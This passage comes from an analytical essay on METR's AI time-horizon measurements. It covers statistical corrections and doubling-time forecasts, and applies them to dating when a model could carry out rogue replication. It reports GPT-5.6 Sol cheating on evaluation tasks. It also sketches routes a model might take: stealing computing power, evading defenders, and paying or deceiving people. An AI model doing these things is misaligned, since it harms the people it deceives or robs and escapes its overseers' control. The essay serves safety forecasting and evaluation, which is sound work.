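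About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Leaving them out usually changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few AI research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other, similar tasks. METR suspects that the model's success on the public tasks was genuine and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

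The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, written by a contributor, reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

With errors like these, the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, just as the highest scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky. A model that solves those tasks gets a longer horizon than it should. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be 25 to 40% lower. The method is rough, and for frontier models in general METR couldn't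 rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

METR had also made a mistake with regularisation, a common statistical technique. Until March 3, 2026, its software penalised steep curves heavily enough to flatten every model's curve. This overstated the 50% horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. METR's correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%.

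METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval. This is true of each choice separately, but most lower the 50% horizon, and together they lower it a lot. When METR corrected for noise and left out the public tasks, four different curves gave estimates for Opus 4.6 of between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, close to the published interval's lower bound of 5.3 hours. An analyst could use METR's data alone to defend an estimate of either five or twelve hours.

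### Higher success rates are harder to measure

The 80% horizon sounds more relevant to real work, but METR measures it less well. METR's fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves only at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon means. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each of four one-hour tasks and a 10% chance of passing a fifth. Its chance on a typical task is 95%, but its average chance on a task picked at random is 78%, below the 80% threshold. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that the random task matters in practice and that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. Kwa replied that METR's figure for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was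 42 minutes. Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones.

METR's staff pointed out that their curve includes every attempt at every task of a given length, so it should be closer to the random-task figure than Moss had assumed. Moss accepted that METR wasn't measuring typical tasks, but doubted that it was measuring random ones either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He or she suggested that Moss's horizons were so short because expert guesses at human times are noisy, and Moss's model would treat that noise as real variation in difficulty. The explanation is plausible, but three competent analyses of nearly the same data still differ by more than a factor of ten.

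Rogue replication might require far higher reliability than 80%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The share of broken or unfair tasks would have to be far below 1%, or even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99%.

### Whose hours count

A task's length depends on who does it. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster than METR's outsiders, as would a top engineer at an AI company. On the other hand, ignoring failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, since a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for unrelated reasons.

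ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. The increase is small because random errors in individual tasks largely average out over about two hundred tasks. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would offset much of the downward correction that METR considered for noise.

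A systematic error has a much larger effect. METR's engineers as a group might be faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind. If that difference were as large as the usual spread in speed between individuals, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28.

This is a level error, a mistake about how capable models are now that moves the whole trend up or down by a constant factor. If METR's engineers were 2.3 times too slow, dividing every human time by 2.3 would correct the mistake. The same curve would then fit each model, with its horizon also divided by 2.3. The ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time, the time in which the frontier horizon doubles. The error would shift a forecast date by about 1.2 doubling times.

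ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as ten hours really take twenty. Progress from one minute to a recorded ten hours would look like 9.2 doublings but would really be 10.2, so each doubling would have taken about 10% less time than METR calculated.

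METR has argued that errors of this kind matter little because its tasks cover a wide range of lengths. But Kwa also relayed a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because it had timed people on so few of the long tasks. When METR revised its tasks in early 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 that last eight hours or more. Changing the tasks also shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a larger change in the growth rate than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

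### What a doubling measures

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. They estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the same things for questions and candidates from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to show how difficulty rises with human time.

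For AI models, difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method predicted better than METR's best logistic curve on all twelve measures they used. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

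Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, as does increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two steps look equal on METR's chart, but the earlier one required a much smaller improvement. A model whose horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15 had become only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability scores without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the plot matched METR's chart almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected time horizons did. METR's straight-line method uses each model's results on every task, so one flat stretch doesn't distort its ranking of models much. The chart may therefore be a good measure of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. For the strongest models, METR's curve and the new curves nearly match, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt Opus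 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in particular.

This is a reason for caution about longer tasks. Many forms of dangerous autonomy would involve projects lasting weeks or months, and nobody has measured how difficulty for AI rises over that range. If difficulty has another flat stretch there, models would pass through several doublings quickly, whereas a steep stretch would slow them down. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the usual checks on a straight-line model wouldn't reveal either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps like degrees Celsius. A forecaster can still use the time horizon if the dangerous event has a known length on the same scale, but should not assume that the next doubling will be as hard as the last.

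### Why failures prove less than successes

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may have the ability and lack a good prompt, the right tool or enough time. Suppose a model could finish 60% of eight-hour tasks, but a limit on output length cuts off a quarter of its attempts. Its measured success rate is 45%, so the evaluator concludes that the model's 50% horizon is below eight hours when it is above.

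Even a competent evaluator's choice of testing software can change a model's measured horizon. When METR moved from its own testing system to one built by the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of the variation was chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did better on the older system by more than chance would explain. METR thinks the older system's prompts and tools probably suited those two models slightly better.

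Measured ability is a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompting and tools, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. Careless testing will lower the measured time horizon and make the model look safer. To tighten the bound, METR tunes its set-up on the practice tasks, chooses among several kinds of scaffolding and checks whether the model hit a limit on how much work it could do. Clymer and colleagues go further by proposing to train the model on human demonstrations.

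The lower bound holds only if the successes are real and the tasks are a fair sample. Cheating can push the measured horizon above the model's true ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results showed, and training aimed at similar tasks can do the same. shash42 noted that METR had published short descriptions of many of its tasks, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A model trained this way might do much worse on the long projects that matter for safety.

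### What to report beside the headline number

Along with the confidence interval, an evaluator should publish how many long tasks there were, how many of them the model never solved, and how many have measured human times. If the model failed only a handful, the evaluator should state the horizon as a minimum. For Opus 4.6, "at least five hours" would have been easier to defend than "twelve hours".

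Readers also need the raw success rates for each range of task lengths, which would reveal a model that fails easy tasks or does badly in one subject. The evaluator should also report the horizon using at least one other reasonable curve and excluding the public tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend also plotting each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans, which would show any flat or steep stretches as METR adds longer tasks.

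The evaluator should report the tools, the limits on each attempt, the effort that went into tuning, and how much the last round of tuning improved the score. If the score was still rising when the evaluator ran out of time, the model's true ability is probably higher. METR (2026) disclosed such limits in its summary of pre-release tests on Claude Opus 5.5. It called the evaluation preliminary and said that it had used five tasks over ten business days of access and that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text. If a model cheats, the evaluator should give the result under each way of counting those attempts.

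The most useful addition to an inability argument is the model's record on the tasks closest to the harm in question, including the number of attempts. For example, if Developer A's model failed all 20 independent survival tests, the company could be 95% confident only that the true success rate was below about 14%, which is not enough for its 5% threshold.

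## Turning a measurement into a date

Developer A can turn a time horizon into a date if it knows the horizon that the dangerous event requires and assumes that the frontier horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. METR's measurements of models released from 2019 to early 2025 give this assumption some support. METR found that exponential growth fitted them much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite by a fixed date. Doubling that speeds up or slows down would give different dates, but the steady case is the simplest and shows which errors change the date most.

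Let H0 be the present horizon, H* the target horizon and D the doubling time in months. After t months, the horizon will be

H0 × 2^(t/D)

Setting this equal to H* and solving for t gives the length of the wait, so

date = today + D × log2(H*/H0)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the present one. Suppose the present horizon is 12 hours and the target is one month of full-time work, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year). The target is then 3.8 doublings away, since four doublings would give 192 hours. A full work-year is 7.4 doublings away. In METR's latest update, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would reach a work-month in about 14 months and a work-year in about 27. At METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 27 and 52 months.

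The 12-hour starting point is only illustrative. It matches the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reported in March 2026, and newer models have longer horizons. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. Faisal (2026) relays this figure in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, from a report by The Information on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

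| Present horizon | Target | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | Work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 12 hours | Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 27 months | 52 months |
| 40 hours | Work-month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours | Work-year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

METR published the update on November 20, 2026. If we count from that day, the frontier would reach a work-month in July 2027 at the faster pace or February 2028 at the slower one, and a work-year in July 2028 or March 2030. All four dates are slightly late, because the count should start at GPT-6 Astra's release, which came before the update. The 40-hour figure is also rough because, according to Faisal, most of the human times in METR's new task set are estimates.

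"Today" in the formula is easy to get wrong. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* used METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, whose last logged update was on May 8. Treating the best model in that file as the current frontier would have given a date about five months too late. METR also skips some releases, and in May it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Developer A should start from its own best internal model, which may be ahead of anything METR has tested.

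### Level errors and slope errors

If a level error has made the measured horizon too short by a factor of f, the event comes earlier than forecast by

D × log2(f)

A factor of two therefore costs one doubling time, whether the target is a month of work or a century of it.

Level errors can still be large. Depending on how METR (2026) counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, the model's horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. Going from 11 to 71 hours takes 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months at the faster pace, and 270 hours is already past the work-month target. The 71-hour estimate excludes the cheating attempts, which removes all the data on several informative long tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, limits that imply dates almost three years apart at the faster pace.

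The target can be wrong in the same way, since the formula uses only the ratio between the two horizons. Both horizons therefore have to be measured in hours of work by the same people. Suppose Developer A's engineers think they could complete a harmful project in 167 hours, but METR's outsiders would take 2.3 times as long. The target on METR's scale is then 384 hours, which delays the date by more than four months at the faster pace.

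The effect of a slope error, a mistake about the doubling time, on the forecast date grows with the number of doublings left. Doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months differ by 3.4 months per doubling, which adds up to 13 months between 12 hours and a work-month, and 25 months between 12 hours and a work-year. When the target is four doublings away, a 25% error in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a twofold level error. Developer A would therefore gain more from measuring its present models better if the target is nearer than that, and from estimating the trend better if it is farther away.

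Moss's Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows the same widening. If growth is steady, its 95% credible interval for when the 50% horizon reaches one month runs from March 2028 to May 2029, or 14 months. For a horizon of 125 years, the interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033, or 28 months.

The two errors often occur together because the latest measurements help set both the starting point and the slope. A trend line drawn through just two models, GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, has a doubling time of 4.6 months and reaches the work-month 17 months later. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, which is also consistent with METR's data, the doubling time is 5.5 months and the wait is 28 months. The lower starting point accounts for only about six of the extra months, and the flatter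 slope accounts for the rest. Real trend lines use more models, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

### Why published doubling times differ

To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, so its method does not build in the exponential growth.

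METR's best-known estimate of the doubling time is "about seven months", for models from 2019 to 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the whole period was 196 days, or about six and a half months, which it still rounded to seven. Over 7.4 doublings, that rounding alone adds about four months.

Other analysts have focused on recent models. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 up to August, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revision, gives an estimate of about 3.5 months, between the four-month trend for 2024 and 2025 together and the three-month trend for 2025 alone. Moss estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

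| Source | Models and tasks | Doubling time | Wait from 12 hours to a work-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 48 months |
| METR | Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 40 months |
| METR | Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 32 months |
| METR | Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 26 months |
| METR | Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 22 months |
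| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025, original tasks | 135 days | 33 months |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 and 2025, revised tasks | 3.5 months | 26 months |
| Moss | Revised tasks | 4.3 months | 32 months |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of period. Horizons grew a little more than threefold per year on the long-run trend and about tenfold per year on the recent one. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the speed-up might be an artefact of METR's coding tasks, since AI companies put much of their effort into coding. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The commentary's preferred explanation is that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks.

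Fitting the trend to a short period gives a more current estimate but leaves fewer models to fit. METR's first suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 relied on six data points. A single release can also change the estimate. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled that to 289 minutes in November, less than four months later. Greenblatt's estimate predates Claude Opus 4.5.

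The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time even when the period is the same. METR's revision lowered its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which came out 32 months apart, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the revised tasks, so the doubling time calculated from these two models falls from 5.6 months to 5.0. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the two trends are based on slightly different groups of models.

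The new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is limited reassurance that the estimate is stable. As METR notes, the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap heavily. A partial change of tasks should have moved the estimate less.

Moss fitted task difficulty, model ability and the trend together, whereas METR estimates each model's horizon separately and then fits a line to the estimates. Moss warns that the resulting interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as exactly known.

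For a target one or two years away, the recent trend is probably the better guide, since the long-run figure averages over a slower period and a faster one. But a forecaster can't be sure the faster period will last. In January 2026, the long-run pace implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. A reasonable range for Developer A would be three to seven months per doubling, with more weight on the lower half.

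### Requiring more or less than 50% success

Every date so far uses the horizon at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Metavert recommends the 80% horizon for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. The 80% horizon is shorter, so it reaches any given target later. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is about 2.5 doublings, or nine months at the faster pace. For Opus 4.6 it was 3.4 doublings, or twelve months.

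On METR's logistic curve, the delay for a required success rate p, compared with 50%, is

(D/β) × log2(p/(1 − p))

A flat curve, with a small β, makes reliability expensive. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6 on METR's original curve and about 0.9 on the refitted curve that counts every attempt at the easiest tasks as a pass. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two curves give these changes to the 50% date:

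| Required success rate | Original curve (β about 0.6) | Refitted curve (β about 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 26 months earlier | 17 months earlier |
| 50% | No change | No change |
| 80% | 12 months later | 8 months later |
| 99% | 40 months later | 26 months later |

The 99% row is not a usable forecast. The original curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, and the refitted one gives nearly four minutes. The difference depends on how the curve handles a few failures at very easy tasks. METR can't yet measure a 99% horizon directly either. That would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on.

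The delay is constant only if horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace. METR says that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same of higher success rates. But a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth in the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier, slower pace after OpenAI's o3. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which would have to double 7.2 times to reach a work-month. That would take 26 months at the faster pace and 50 at the slower one. Noise may instead have inflated the recent 50% estimates, which commenters said some METR staff also suspected. If so, the 50% trend would be misleading, not the 80% trend.

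The date also depends on how the 80% horizon is defined. Under steady growth, Moss expects the 50% horizon to reach one month in September 2028. The 80% horizon follows in February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty, but not until October 2030 for a task picked at random, because some tasks of that length are much harder than others. These delays of 5 and 25 months are the same for the 125-year target, as expected for a level shift.

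The 5% row matters most for Developer A's inability argument, since the event the argument concerns requires success in only 5% of attempts. Opus 4.6 already had about a 17% chance of completing a work-month task on the original curve, and about a 6% chance on the refitted curve. Nobody has checked either figure, since METR's tasks stopped at 30 hours. But a developer that plans around the date for 50% success may be more than a year too late.

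### Choosing the target horizon

The target horizon is the weakest input to the formula, and analysts have used very different targets. METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on a 20-hour horizon being too short for either of the harms it considered. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that a six-month horizon would probably let AI companies roughly double the speed of their research. Moss considers 125 years a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. Moving the target from one month to 125 years adds 10.6 doublings, which take just over three years at the faster pace and just over six at the slower one.

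METR's 20 hours was a floor, a horizon below which it was confident that a model would fail, whereas the other two numbers are guesses at what would be enough to succeed. The argument that a model is incapable of the harm starts to weaken once its horizon reaches the floor, so a developer that plans around a horizon sufficient for the harm will prepare too late. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is already twice METR's floor, although METR could make a new argument for a higher one.

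The date also depends on whether a month means 167 working hours or about 730 clock hours, a difference of 2.1 doublings. Moss seems to use clock hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, a five-hour horizon at the end of 2025 would reach 167 hours in late 2027, almost a year before Moss's date for the one-month target.

Developer A could work out a target from its own event, the 30-day survival test. The task's length is the time a skilled person would spend working on it, not the 30 days the test lasts. That person might need 60 hours to set up the computers and find paying work, then an hour or two a day to keep everything running, for a total of about 100 hours. This figure would be a guess, because nobody has timed people doing it. Such guesses are often far off even for ordinary software tasks. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on Moss's analysis, recalled hearing that for some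 tasks only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured times. A threefold error would move the date by 1.6 doubling times, and guesses about such an unfamiliar project could easily be worse.

Adding up the hours may be the wrong way to estimate the horizon a project requires. Suppose a project has four independent stages of 40 hours each, and a failure at any stage ends it. To have a 50% chance of finishing, a model needs about an 84% chance at each stage. On the flatter of the two curves for Opus 4.6, this requires a 50% horizon of about 650 hours. Treating the project as a single 160-hour task gives a required horizon of only 160 hours, which is two doublings shorter. No existing data show which answer is closer. A model that could notice and repair its mistakes would need less than 650 hours, while one facing active defenders might need more.

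If a model already passes the survival test occasionally, Developer A can extrapolate from its success rate instead of choosing a target. On the logistic curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success at a given task by 2^β, which is about 1.5 for the flatter curve and 1.9 for the steeper one. A model that passes in 1% of attempts would need about 4 doublings to reach 5% on the flatter curve (roughly 14 months at the faster pace) and 2.6 on the steeper one (roughly 9 months). This method uses the dangerous project itself instead of an analogy with software tasks. However, measuring a rate near 1% takes hundreds of trials, and a model that has never passed gives Developer A no starting point. Until a model passes, the company should calculate dates for several targets, including the floor, and publish its reasons for each.

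## Correcting for uneven ability across kinds of work

The formula for the date uses a single current time horizon, but a model's time horizon differs across kinds of work. METR's headline figure mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rogue replication might also require a model to use websites designed for people, deal with customers and judge whom to trust. If models are much weaker at something replication requires, a date based on software work will be too early. A harm that requires only what models do best could arrive before that date.

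### One model, many time horizons

In a 2025 follow-up study, METR applied the same method to other kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model looks at a screen and clicks and types as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at perceiving the screen. Horizons for physical work were shorter by a similar factor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of two to three hours on METR's software tasks but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

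A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If computer use improves as fast as software, it will reach any given horizon 19 to 24 months later than software does at 3.6 months per doubling, or three to four years later at seven months per doubling. AI companies may have narrowed the gap since 2025, because they can aim training at a weak skill and improve it faster than the rest.

Ability varies within software too. A model might have a two-hour horizon for finding faults in unfamiliar code and a 32-hour horizon for writing new code to a clear specification. If its success rate falls equally steeply in both as tasks get longer, its horizon on an equal mix will be eight hours, which matches neither kind of work. A different mix would give a different figure. METR points out that the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the result.

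Models can far exceed their measured horizon on some kinds of work. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra noted that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had moved a very large game to a new platform. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than a simple reading of the horizon would suggest. All three projects had very clear specifications. A compiler, for instance, either translates a test program correctly or doesn't, so an agent can find and fix its mistakes without asking anyone.

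On some sets of tasks, the time a task takes a person may not predict a model's success at all. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. If this held for rogue replication, where a model might support itself through such jobs, knowing how long a job takes a person would not help Developer A predict whether its model could do it.

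*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) offers a comparison using 17 unusual machine learning problems. Its author could not afford to time people, and instead asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on each problem. These estimates gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours (95% confidence interval 22 to 62 hours), three times METR's estimate. The difference may not be real, because the author's own guesses of the human times for three of the problems were three to eight times shorter than the models' estimates. Adjusting for these guesses brings the horizons close to METR's, though the author thinks this is probably a coincidence.

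The growth rate is better supported. Horizons on WeirdML doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, or every 5.7 months after the adjustment. METR's estimates for recent years are mostly similar or somewhat faster, which suggests that the same causes drove progress on both sets of tasks.

The WeirdML results also show unevenness within a single benchmark. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for reaching high scores than for reaching low ones, even where the predicted human time was the same. The author suggests that a person could take a day to solve either a problem that needs a brilliant insight and little code or one that needs only a lot of routine code, but AI would have a huge advantage on the routine one. Errors in the predicted times could explain part of the pattern, although Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time converts unevenly into difficulty for AI.

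### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements with tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Across the old and new tasks, the frontier horizon doubled every 3.6 months. This makes it less likely that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was a quirk of the old tasks, which only went up to 30 hours. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, which could distort the growth rate.

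The results were weaker where feedback is slow or unclear. A program can check within minutes whether code runs faster, but a team that chooses a new research direction may wait months to learn whether it chose well, and may never know what the alternative would have produced. METR included tests of judgement because automating AI research would require a lot of it.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers graded the designs. The designer of an evaluation has to foresee flaws that would make it worthless even if it runs perfectly, such as models being able to pass it without having the ability it is meant to measure. According to Newsroom America, which summarised coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. Newsroom America also reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar"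 at the task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These two results are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's standard without being useful to its staff. The grade is better evidence of a trend, since it compares models a year apart, and the lack of any useful designs is better evidence that nobody should hand this work over to models yet. But even that conclusion depends on how strict the graders were, since METR's researchers might also reject most of the designs their human colleagues propose.

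In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR also used when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. No program can prove that an argument is good, so human ratings serve as the answer key. A model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right, but matching them less closely than people do still suggests weaker judgement, or at least judgement that humans don't share.

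Neither test gives a time horizon for judgement, so a forecaster can't tell how many doublings separate the designs METR rejected from those it would use, and can't apply the 3.6-month doubling time to that gap. The update supports a fast trend for work that is easy to check and shows that at least two other abilities are behind.

### The latest skill and the earliest route

To include these differences in a forecast, Developer A needs to break the harmful project down into possible routes and the skills each one requires. A route becomes usable when the AI acquires the last skill it requires, and the harm becomes possible as soon as any route is usable.

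Suppose Developer A's red team finds two ways for a model to fund rogue replication. It could earn money from freelance work or steal computing power. Either way, it would have to run its own servers and evade defenders. One possible future might look like this:

| Skill | Needed to earn money | Needed to steal computing power | Date it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running servers | Yes | Yes | March 2027 |
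| Evading defenders | Yes | Yes | October 2028 |
| Freelance work | Yes | No | June 2029 |
| Stealing computing power | No | Yes | January 2028 |

The earning route opens in June 2029 and the stealing route in October 2028, so rogue replication becomes possible in October 2028. Weakness at freelance work doesn't prevent this, because the model can steal instead. Evading defenders sets the date because both routes depend on it. If models learned to evade defenders in early 2027, rogue replication would become possible in January 2028, when they learn to steal.

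If the red team leaves a route off this list, the forecast can only be too late. Including a skill that the model doesn't need has the same effect. Overlooking a requirement makes the forecast too early, which is the safer mistake.

In practice, nobody knows the dates in the last column, and a forecaster can't simply use the latest median. Take three skills, each with a 50% chance of arriving by December 2029, and assume that they are independent. If the project needs all three, the chance that it is possible by then is

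0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If any one is enough, the project remains impossible only if all three fail to arrive, so the chance is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

When each skill's forecast has the same spread as Developer A's original forecast, the project's median date is March 2033 if it needs all three skills and May 2028 if it needs only one. The forecasts for the individual skills are identical in both cases.

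The skills are unlikely to be independent, however. A larger training run or a better algorithm can improve many abilities at once, and a shortage of chips can slow them all down. Correlation moves both results towards 50%. If the three skills always arrived together, having one would mean having all of them, and the chance would be 50% either way. The table below shows the results for intermediate levels of correlation, assuming that the logarithms of the three waiting times follow a joint bell curve.

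| Correlation between each pair of skills | Chance by December 2029 if all are needed | Chance by December 2029 if one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 (always together) | 50% | 50% |

The assumption that the skills are independent is especially risky at the early end of the range, because when one skill arrives surprisingly early, the others tend to as well. In this example, the 5th percentile for each skill is August 2027. If the project needs all three and they are independent, its 5th percentile is February 2029, which seems to give Developer A another 18 months. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all three arrive by February 2029 is about 14% instead of 5%.

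When one route is enough, assuming independence has the opposite effect and makes the early tail too early. For three independent routes with the same dates, the 5th percentile would be May 2027. Developer A could avoid both errors by simulating many possible futures. In each, it would draw a shared rate of AI progress, then a separate delay for each skill, and find which route opens first.

### When people or tools can supply a missing skill

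A weak skill delays a project only if the model can't get around it. A burglar doesn't need to be a locksmith if they can hire one or find an open window.

A model can often use tools instead of a visual interface, because many online services accept text commands from programs. It can rent a server this way, for example. The 40 to 100-fold gap would then matter only for steps that have no such alternative, and those steps may be short. If the frontier software horizon is 40 hours and the old ratio still holds, the computer-use horizon is between 24 minutes and an hour. That could be long enough to open an account, even in a project that needs weeks of programming. Developer A should therefore ask how long the model must use each skill without a break, instead of requiring a horizon as long as the whole project in every skill.

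People can also make up for skills a model lacks. A model that can't handle physical equipment, for example, might pay someone to do it. Earlier, Developer A decided that any human help after the start of its survival test would count as a failure. That rule makes sense for hints from the testers, but getting help by paying or deceiving people is one of the model's own abilities. The test should allow this kind of help, perhaps with actors playing the people the model contacts. Otherwise the company will treat a missing skill as a barrier even when the model could get someone else to do the work.

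Employees can supply judgement when AI speeds up research. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The better model still helped substantially when people were directing the AI in both groups.

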